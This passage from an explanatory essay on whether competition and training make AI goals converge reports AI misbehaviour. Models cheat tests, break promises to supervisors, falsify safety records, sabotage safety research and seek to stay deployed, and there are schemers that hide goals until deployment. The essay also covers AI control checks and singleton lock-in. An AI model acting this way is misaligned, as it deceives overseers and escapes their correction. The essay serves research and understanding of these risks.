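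Taylor uses *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, to model how the two might mix. It works like a betting market in which more and more programs trade on whether each statement is true. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms can neither prove nor disprove them. The price of an undecidable statement could settle at almost any level, so thinking doesn't force everyone to agree. But traders also move that price as they bring it into line with other prices, and nobody can always tell in advance which statements are undecidable. The market therefore has no separate group of prices that thinking doesn't affect.

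A more familiar argument concerns changes of concepts. If someone's map of a house is correct but lacks detail, they can add the detail and still find every room they cared about. If the house turns out to have more rooms, with different doors between them, they have to distort the old map to fit, and there may be several ways to do so. Taylor thinks advances in physics have been more like the second case. People who learn physics sometimes feel that it rules out free will or morality, and they have to decide what their old values now refer to.

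lumpenspace cites Taylor's argument in support of the claim that narrow goals are hard to keep, but it also creates a difficulty for convergence. If nothing in the new physics determines how to adapt an old goal, two agents that both began by wanting paperclips could adapt the goal differently and end up further apart. Learning more about the world would then have made them less alike.

A commenter objected to the idea that goals depend on ability, because people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that ability limits which goals an agent can understand. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. That is hard to deny, but it fits Bostrom's own exception for simple minds and complicated goals, and it doesn't stop an intelligent mind from wanting something simple.

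It is an open question how much values change. The relationship between intelligence and values can be drawn as an angle on a graph, where 90 degrees means they are independent and 0 means they are fully aligned. Taylor guesses that the angle is about 3 degrees, and a commenter guessed 60, though Taylor admits that it isn't clear what the angle would measure. They disagree widely about how close Land's position is to the truth, and neither has offered a way to find out.

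### Whether a drive to think leaves room for other goals

A commenter in the 2026 debate suspected that Land was tacitly assuming that an agent with a drive to think for its own sake can't have any other final goal. The commenter thought this was false and gave friendship as a counterexample. Two people who want to be friends forever may both have to keep learning and changing, or they will run out of things to enjoy together. They have to become more intelligent to achieve their goal, but their goal is still friendship.

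Taylor offered a more modest reading of Land. On this reading, the drive to think doesn't have to be an agent's only final goal, or a final goal at all, but the agent will stop becoming more intelligent if another drive regularly overrules it. The friends would meet this condition. A paperclip maker would also meet it for nearly all of its existence if it kept improving its mind until near the end of the universe and only then started making paperclips. Taylor called this an edge case for Land and noted that people disagree about how plausible it is.

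Taylor also suggested how a mind might escape a fixed goal without any competition. One part of the mind would score possible futures by a simple rule and never improve, while the parts that predict and plan kept getting better. The improving parts might develop drives of their own and find ways round the scoring part. Humans may have got round the rewards that evolution gave them in a similar way. This is a reason to doubt that a crude goal would last, but the new drives could be for almost anything. An advocate of orthogonality could accept all of this and add that the mind might later settle on a stable goal that is just as arbitrary.

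Agents that all valued intelligence for its own sake might still want different things. Another critic pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, since mathematics alone can grow in any number of directions. Two such agents might fight over the same computers because they wanted to think about different things. Saying that both want "more intelligence" would hide this disagreement, just as saying that two people both want "a better country" hides theirs.

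### Whether more intelligence would be good

Land and lumpenspace largely welcome the future they predict. lumpenspace said in the discussion that a universe full of paperclips would have no value, while one organised around growing intelligence could create new value. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, also praises the outcome he predicts, in which the universe's "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

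The claim that competition will produce minds that care only about intelligence and the claim that this would be good need separate arguments. Selection favours whatever spreads, including harmful things such as smallpox. Someone could therefore accept the first claim and still want to prevent the outcome. Conversely, Land points out that even if such minds would be a disaster for humanity, that is no evidence that they won't arise.

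lumpenspace's argument for the praise is in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The essay concedes that present human values are fragile, but doubts that the human brain is the only thing that could lead the universe towards understanding and beauty. That may be right. It doesn't follow that the winners of an unrestrained competition would care about beauty, since they would be there because they were good at competing.

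The critic who brought up friendship thought greater human intelligence was good, but only because of the human concerns it would serve. Taylor thinks intelligence is good more generally, and might value dogs as much as people if dogs were as clever. Even so, Taylor would not want greater intelligence for an AI that tortured people. Pollack answers Land more directly, arguing that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose any goals they like, including the human attachments that Land dismisses as "monkey business".

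## What training AI on behaviour leaves open about its motives

Researchers can train an AI system, see what it does in new situations, and then train another copy under different conditions, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of hunger. This makes AI training a useful test of whether selecting for effective behaviour also produces a particular final goal.

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a *grader*, usually another program, scores each attempt. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely.

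Suppose a model cheats on a coding test with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training can raise or lower. If cheating earns a reward of r₁ and honest work earns r₀, the average reward rises with z at the rate

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

and gradient descent changes z in proportion to that rate. The replicator equation for two types contains the same product, with their shares in place of p and 1 − p. For a reward difference of 1, the rate is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent, and zero if the model never cheats. Training can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries, just as selection can't spread a trait that no agent has.

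Training also differs from natural selection in other ways. Gradient descent changes a single network, which has no offspring and no population of rivals. It calculates how each weight affected the outcome, while natural selection keeps or removes whole organisms, with their good and bad traits together. Any competition during training is between tendencies inside the one network.

### Several motives, one training record

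In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) treat training as a contest of this kind. They call any computation that affects an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, such as a circuit that makes a robot pick up litter when it sees some. If picking up litter earns a reward, training strengthens the circuit's influence over what the robot does. A motive is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result. They predict how a motive will fare by asking what it would make the AI do in training, and how much those actions would increase the motive's influence once the AI is in use.

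In the main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. Some tests contain mistakes, and an agent that passes those too gets more reward, so wanting to write correct code isn't the fittest motive. Wanting a high number in the training log works as well as wanting the reward, as long as passing tests is the agent's best way to raise the number. If the agent could edit the log directly, it could raise the number without raising the reward, and this motive would lose its advantage.

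Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence, such as being the system that developers deploy.
- *Schemers* want something that influence would help them get later, such as paperclips in the distant future, and pursue good scores as a means.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of local drives, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing users, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

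Suppose a desire for reward and a desire for distant paperclips both favour cheating, and z is the sum of their contributions. Raising either contribution has the same effect on z, so each successful cheat strengthens both desires. Similarly, the paperclip maker and the diamond maker kept equal shares as long as both reinvested everything.

Other features of training may favour one motive over another. A single goal that covers every task takes less of the network to represent than a long list of drives, and it still works when a new task appears. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers, especially if the tasks vary widely. Pressure for speed favours kludges, because habits are quicker than reasoning. It also favours fitness-seekers over schemers, which must work out why a good score would serve their distant goal. But there are far more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward,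 which some people take as a reason to expect schemers. A commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals networks readily learn.

A schemer might also turn into a reward-seeker. If it only ever needs to score well during training, the part of the network that determines when to stop pursuing scores goes unused and may weaken. This could be how means become ends, as Land claims they do, although the end would be a good score rather than intelligence.

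Developers can try to tell these motives apart using honest tests, which truthfully offer an AI a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. The table shows what Mallen and Shlegeris's reasoning implies for a competent AI with each motive.

| Motive | In training | In an honest test | Once in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Scores well | Takes the reward | Unclear if nothing scores it |
| Deployment | Scores well | Probably declines | Tries to stay in use |
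| A distant goal | Scores well | Probably declines | Seeks long-term power |
| Mixed local drives | Scores well | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |

An AI that declines a reward may have the motive its developers intended, or it may be hiding a different one. If developers keep discarding the AIs that accept the reward, they select for both kinds of AI.

### Where the objection came from

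*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is an influential source of the worry about schemers. They argued that a network trained to do well at a task may itself become an optimiser, searching for actions that serve some goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its training rewards. In the worst case, which they called deceptive alignment, the network behaves perfectly during training because it expects this to help it pursue its own goal later.

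A network can also learn the wrong goal without deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Its behaviour looked correct until the coin was somewhere else.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption that a system trained with rewards will want reward. A reward changes the network, much as a chisel changes a block of stone, but the network need not represent reward at all. On this view the order of events matters, because an AI penalised early on for a clumsy cheat may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find this view somewhat plausible, and accept that if it is right, their model would be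 little help in predicting motives.

### Wanting to score well

Fitness-seeking comes closest to being a goal that selection on behaviour would produce in many different systems. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Mallen and Shlegeris work, gives two reasons to expect it: it is a simple goal that works across all of training, and it doesn't require reasoning about a more distant purpose.

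Even so, fitness-seekers can want different things. One might want a high total reward for its current task, while another cares only about the return that training uses to reinforce its present action. The return at step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 2 ten steps from now adds only about 0.7 to the return, so the second agent would rather have a reward of 1 immediately. The first agent would wait. But if training gives one undiscounted score at the end of each task, as is common for language models, the two behave identically.

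Fitness-seekers also have separate interests. Each copy of a reward-seeking AI seeks reward for itself, so it would report another copy for misbehaving if the report earned it a reward. By contrast, two AIs whose goal is to make paperclips could work together, because paperclips made by either one would serve both AIs' goal.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current systems that write expected answers directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. This behaviour is consistent with fitness-seeking, but also with a kludge. The earlier essay calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise, and says real systems will probably have less clear-cut motives than its examples.

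An AI's motive may also change. An AI that wants reward might discover that nobody is scoring it any more and have to decide what it wants instead. If one copy acquired an ambitious long-term goal, it would have a reason to spread that goal through shared notes and messages, and copies that cared only about their current score would have little reason to resist. Redwood Research therefore doubts that AIs capable of seizing power would still be fitness-seekers.

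### Testing which authority a model follows

Looking for a hidden fact about what an AI wants may be a mistake. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" only as a way to predict behaviour. Different motives still predict different behaviour when circumstances change, so researchers can test those predictions.

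Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it complete the task.

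The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a stage of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The trend also appeared in trivial coding-style choices, though it was weaker and less consistent on some tasks. The test can't distinguish an AI that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, because both follow the grader while it is scoring them.

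Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another company's model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the same kind of training does not necessarily make every model equally inclined to follow its grader's preferences.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined how o3's written reasoning changed over one stage of training. The share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. They suggest that training may "convergently select" for reasoning about graders and oversight, because such reasoning helps with many tasks. But they found it hard to say whether the model wanted approval for its own sake.

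Later training made the evidence harder to interpret. In a test that tempted the model to falsify safety records, the share of attempts that included reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its reasons down.

### The same cheating, described differently

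In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process whose scoring had such flaws. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Some sabotaged safety research or cooperated with malicious users.

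Anthropic's researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, preventing the cheating altogether also worked, as did varied safety training.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1. Models that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

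Judged only by the submitted code, both groups behaved in much the same way, so that behaviour can't have determined what the models learned about how to act elsewhere. But the two groups had different instructions, and cheating with permission is arguably obedience. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine motive, but not that two models with identical instructions and behaviour would end up with different motives.

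Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. Cheating against instructions fits a dishonest character, who would probably do other bad things, while cheating with permission fits an obedient one. If this is right, a model's motives depend heavily on associations it learned during pretraining.

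Those associations are hard to change. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then approved of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models not trained on the documents. An AI's stated beliefs may therefore reveal little about how it will generalise. The result is also a reason for some caution about Højmark and colleagues' method, which relies on similar documents, although their documents clearly changed what the models did.

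Other replications have produced more mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that open models learned to cheat consistently but became broadly misaligned only in some runs. One version of the Olmo model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65 per cent of trials, while other models that cheated showed little change. Jose and Stastny note that the UK team found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

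Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the two prompts had opposite meanings. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. A model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

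### Which kind of convergence training supports

Training most strongly supports convergence of methods. Systems with different motives learn to do whatever scores well, and some of what they learn may carry over to new situations. For example, Krakovna and Kramar's result about avoiding shutdown, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), holds even though the training rewards do not determine the agent's goal.

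There is also some evidence that models converge in structure. Reward-seekers and schemers both need to represent what their grader rewards, and models from different companies seem to do so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A kludge would not need such a representation if its drives happened to suit the tasks.

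AIs may also converge on the same ends, but under narrower conditions than they converge on the same methods. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) makes a similar point about biology. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both were vertebrates that hunted fish in water. Invertebrates in the same water did not evolve that shape. Fitness-seeking probably requires an AI that understands its own training, and training varied enough that a set of local drives would fail.

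An AI that met these conditions could still change its goals later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the model leaves out reflection, which may turn out to be the main source of AI motives, and that it barely covers culture. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors, and AIs that share memories and learn from one another may develop cultures of their own.

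## Whether one dominant agent could stop the process

An agent more powerful than all the others combined could try to keep reflection and culture from changing anyone's goals, including its own. Selection requires rivals and variation, so an agent that eliminated both could keep an arbitrary goal. In the replicator equation, if one type holds all the resources, its fitness equals the average fitness, and its share stays at 100 per cent. The statue maker could then spend half its resources on statues every period without losing any of its share.

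A *singleton* is a single agent or authority strong enough to prevent any rival from arising. *Lock-in* is a state in which something protects a set of goals or institutions from change for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, says that if a singleton's values don't change, those values are locked in. Whether a singleton could lock in any goal it chose depends mainly on how fast it takes over, how often errors get into its goal, and how many resources it must devote to policing everyone else.

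### The speed of the first takeover

lumpenspace, who expects competition to favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake, calls lock-in the strongest objection to that view. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a crude goal might not have to stay competitive for ever, because the agent that holds it only has to win once.

Suppose the statue maker starts with twice the resources of a rival that reinvests everything, and spends 1 per cent of its resources on statues each month. The rival needs 69 months to catch up. After a year the statue maker still has 1.77 times as much as the rival. If that is enough to eliminate the rival, selection will not remove the statue maker's goal.

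In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that an organisation might use advanced AI to take over the world and permanently lock in its values. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) replies that only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems remotely capable of this, the one in which a single AI quickly becomes more able than all of humanity. Hanson doubts that scenario and finds it easy to imagine many immortal agents continuing to compete.

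In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill later argued that rulers don't need to secure permanent power all at once. A world government that could probably last 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A dominant government can last for ever only if its risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first stage and halves at each later stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a stage, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, and it will eventually lose power.

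### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom saw a singleton as a way to protect what people value from selection. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes people who have copied their minds into computers and who hire outside software to handle their arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions. Anyone who keeps these abilities loses out to more efficient rivals. The world might end up full of complex, productive software but without any conscious beings. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but thinks we have no strong reason to rule them out.

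One remedy would be to prevent such agents from arising. Bostrom thinks this would fail, because some people alive today would give up leisure or hand over their thinking to get ahead. Growth, learning and new combinations of abilities also produce new variants even when copying is perfect. The other remedy is to change which traits are fit, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thinking and subsidising people who do their own.

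Suppose workers own half of a country's resources and increase them by 5 per cent a year, while hobbyists own the other half and increase them by 4 per cent. A tax that moves half a percentage point of growth from workers to hobbyists lets both grow by 4.5 per cent, so the hobbyists keep their share. But a neighbouring country with only workers still grows by 5 per cent. The ratio of the first country's resources to its neighbour's falls to 62 per cent of its initial value after 100 years and to 9 per cent after 500, so selection now acts among countries instead of among people. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a single dominant agent, could control evolution, because it has no neighbours.

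A singleton could be, for example, a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. It could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, as long as it could step in later. But a singleton that valued paperclips could use the same powers to protect that goal just as effectively. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton might increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

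*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for adapting existing liberal institutions to the far future instead of building radical new ones. This might avoid some of the danger, but Bostrom's argument about neighbours also applies to liberal countries if their institutions slow their growth and nobody enforces the same rules elsewhere.

### Copies that fail together

To keep a goal, an agent first has to store it without errors. Suppose it keeps three copies, compares them every day, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy independently has a probability p of failing on a given day, the probability that at least two fail is

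3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. A billion years contain about 365 billion days, so the agent should expect the majority to fail about once in that time.

The calculation also assumes that nothing can damage all the copies at once. Suppose one failure in 1,000 comes from a shared fault, such as a mistake in the program that compares the copies. The table gives the expected number of days in a billion years on which the agent would lose its goal.

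| Number of copies | If all failures are independent | If one failure in 1,000 is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 366 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 365 |

Adding copies almost eliminates the independent failures and does nothing about the shared ones.

### The case that lock-in could last

Karnofsky (2021) admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that no in-depth technical report supported the idea of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) supplied one in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will or should do this.

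Past regimes fell to invasions, revolts, new technology and quarrels over who should succeed a dead leader. They might not have lasted much longer with immortal leaders. The report, which Forethought also published as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. The argument relies more on replacing soldiers and officials, who can change sides, with AI systems that share the regime's goal.

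In the discussion of the report, Finnveden estimated how much storage a goal would need. At a published error rate for computer memory, a single bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years uncorrected. With three copies of every bit, corrected daily by majority vote, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still contain about a million errors. Five copies would give about a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors. Keeping all five copies in each of five places, to protect the data from earthquakes and careless owners, brings the total to 25 times the original storage.

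Trammell, a commenter, asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for backups would be at a disadvantage against rivals. Finnveden replied that it would if all its data needed this protection, but that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take little storage.

Interpreting the goal is harder than storing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes the long survival of some religions and political institutions partly to texts that people can copy unchanged. But a text doesn't contain answers to questions its writers never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind that understands the goal, and restarting it from its original state whenever a difficult question arises. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American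 constitution.

An AI also has to learn in order to act, and learning might change its goals even if every bit of its memory is correct. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose several checks on systems that have learned a lot:

- Less experienced copies supervise them and can veto dangerous actions.
- Testers run them through simulated situations and inspect their internal computations.
- Several fresh copies of the original hear the same evidence in different orders, to see whether they reach the same decision.
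- The institution regularly resets them to a version it has tested.

Bostrom had earlier suggested something similar for a person who wants to improve their own mind. They could give a copy of themselves the power to reverse any change that the copy thinks the original wouldn't have wanted.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself, but less sure that AI systems would adopt the intended goal and keep it. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

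### A mistake that every copy makes

Wei Dai raised the problem of shared faults in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*. In his example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the AIs accept it because they share the flaw in reasoning that it relies on. They replace what they wanted to make with something else, and none of their checks detects the error.

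Current language models give some reason to take this seriously. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but those that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. Copies of a single model would presumably share even more.

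*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.5, 15 voters are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than two. The formula measures how much the total vote varies, so it can't give the probability of a rare disaster, but it shows how quickly extra copies stop helping.

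Finnveden agreed that a civilisation which keeps thinking about its values can't be sure its reasoning is correct, but it could repeat the reasoning under many different conditions, or have many different people and AIs review it. An extremely cautious civilisation could ban anything that looked like philosophy, although Finnveden thought this a bad idea. Dai doubted that a ban would work, because using new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Dai also thought that how much of the future's value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was possible, since a method that sacrificed 99 per cent of that value would be unattractive even if it were possible.

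### The work of staying in power

lumpenspace's main reply to the singleton objection is that winning is not "a retirement plan". A singleton has to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and police its own descendants, so it still needs to be very intelligent. lumpenspace also doubts that a neural network would protect its goal as neatly as an ideal utility maximiser, or keep it after noticing that it was an accident of training.

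A dominant agent may well need great intelligence to stay in power, but a paperclip maker would have every reason to become that intelligent. If it then stopped becoming more intelligent, it would have no rival to lose resources to. A serious mistake could still destroy it, but an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake could take its place only if one had survived or later arose.

Stopping the process may also take less than lumpenspace suggests. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would mainly have to stop others from building powerful weapons or escaping into space, and might have to suppress a few dangerous ideas. They also consider a much stricter option, in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people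 would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, it would cost about $7 trillion a year.

Watching other AI systems would be harder, because the institution may not understand the plans of a more capable system. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might have to ban AI better than its own. A ban would make policing easier by holding back everyone's intelligence, which is the opposite of what lumpenspace expects. But an institution that stopped all progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

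Hanson points out that things which can live forever rarely keep the same values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". These examples are good evidence against assuming that immortality brings stability, but weaker evidence that values would change under a regime that can restart its original decision-makers, since no firm or nation has been able to do that.

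### Competition inside one agent

Some of Land's readers use the name Pythia for an intelligence that wants only more power. One of them argues that a singleton would tend to become Pythia even without outside rivals, because a large mind has parts that behave somewhat like agents, and the parts that seek power tend to gain it at the expense of the others.

Suppose a singleton contains many planning programs, and one of them is good at attracting computing time, whether or not its plans are useful. It starts with a millionth of the total, and each day its share grows by 1 per cent relative to the rest. After about 1,390 days it has half the computing time. If the singleton restored the original shares every 100 days, the program's share would never exceed about three millionths.

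The reader who made the argument concedes that this sort of defence might work. A powerful system could reload an earlier, uncorrupted version of itself or check for changes in its values, and could probably think of a better defence. The writer therefore thinks that pure power-seeking is probably not bound to win. But resets help only while the part of the mind that orders them remains sound. If the original version already had a fault there, reloading it would bring the fault back.

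Finnveden compares random errors in a civilisation to cancer. Such errors might be more likely to split it into squabbling factions than to change its values gradually, so any institution with rivals would want to prevent them, whatever its goals. A singleton has less outside pressure to keep its parts in order, because there is no unified enemy to conquer it if they start fighting.

### Distant rivals and distant descendants

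If a singleton never meets a rival, only its own mistakes, natural disasters and internal competition can change its goal. But taking over Earth doesn't rule out rivals from elsewhere. Hanson expects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away, which leaves plenty of time for a lock-in lasting millions of years.

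A singleton that expects to meet distant rivals has a reason to gather resources and improve its weapons early, whatever its goal. If defenders have the advantage when the civilisations meet, each can keep its territory and its own goal. If attackers have the advantage, the stronger civilisation may eliminate the weaker one, but it could be stronger because it started earlier or had more stars nearby. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. A singleton that controls its own group of galaxies by then will have no further outside rivals.

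A singleton that spreads through space could also create rivals by accident. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony on one side would wait up to 200,000 years for an answer from the other. So each colony would have to rely on its own copy of the goal and its own checks. Bostrom suggests giving every colony a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, with stricter tests for its successors as technology improves. Finnveden and colleagues add that colonies could carry the same rules for settling differences between them.

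Even a small error rate matters when there are many colonies. If a singleton settled 100 billion star systems, with a one in a billion chance of losing its goal at each, about 100 colonies would end up with a different goal. If any of these colonies expanded faster than the others while some systems were still empty, it could claim a large share of the empty systems, and selection would start again. Once every system had an owner, the outcome would depend on whether defence was easier than attack. If it was, the 100 colonies would remain a tiny minority, because none of them could take its neighbours' territory.

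Bostrom notes that a singleton could delay settling space widely until it had reliable ways of controlling its colonies. It could also settle only a few neighbouring stars, where messages take years instead of millennia. Finnveden and colleagues think that would be enough to survive the end of the Earth, but such a small civilisation would have little to defend itself with if a larger one arrived.

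## Whether AI systems now evolve by natural selection

No singleton controls the development of AI today, and companies and armies compete to have the most effective systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential systems will therefore be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

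*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can therefore be selfish without having selfish motives. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for people to understand.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents goals together with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might tell its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent has more options, so it will generally do better. How much better depends on how likely it is to get caught. If breaking a rule earns £100,000 and the fine is £1 million, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of getting caught gains £50,000 on average, but one with a chance above 10 per cent loses money.

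Competition also encourages people to stop checking their AIs' work. A company whose AI has written successful adverts for a year may let it plan whole campaigns, then give it a bank account and the power to hire staff. Rivals that keep paying people to supervise their AIs fall behind. Hendrycks concludes that it wouldn't be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

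In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen thought such an extreme conclusion needed a mathematical model with two features. The first is that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can set terms for an AI, as they do for an employee, and stop investing in it if it shirks. Both features affect which AIs spread, but neither guarantees a good outcome, since an AI can please its user and harm everyone else.

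### Breeding and natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares populations on several scales, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and whether small changes have small effects. Lenski's bacteria would be a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while AI development is a marginal one because engineers make large changes on purpose and companies borrow improvements from one another.

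Borrowing weakens selection, as learning does, because a good idea can spread without any lineage replacing another. It also makes AI systems alike. Two companies' models may share a feature because one company copied the other, rather than through independent convergence.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have selected strongly against dogs that attack people, so most breeds are friendly. Fierce competition between AI products could likewise favour docile AIs if customers want docility.

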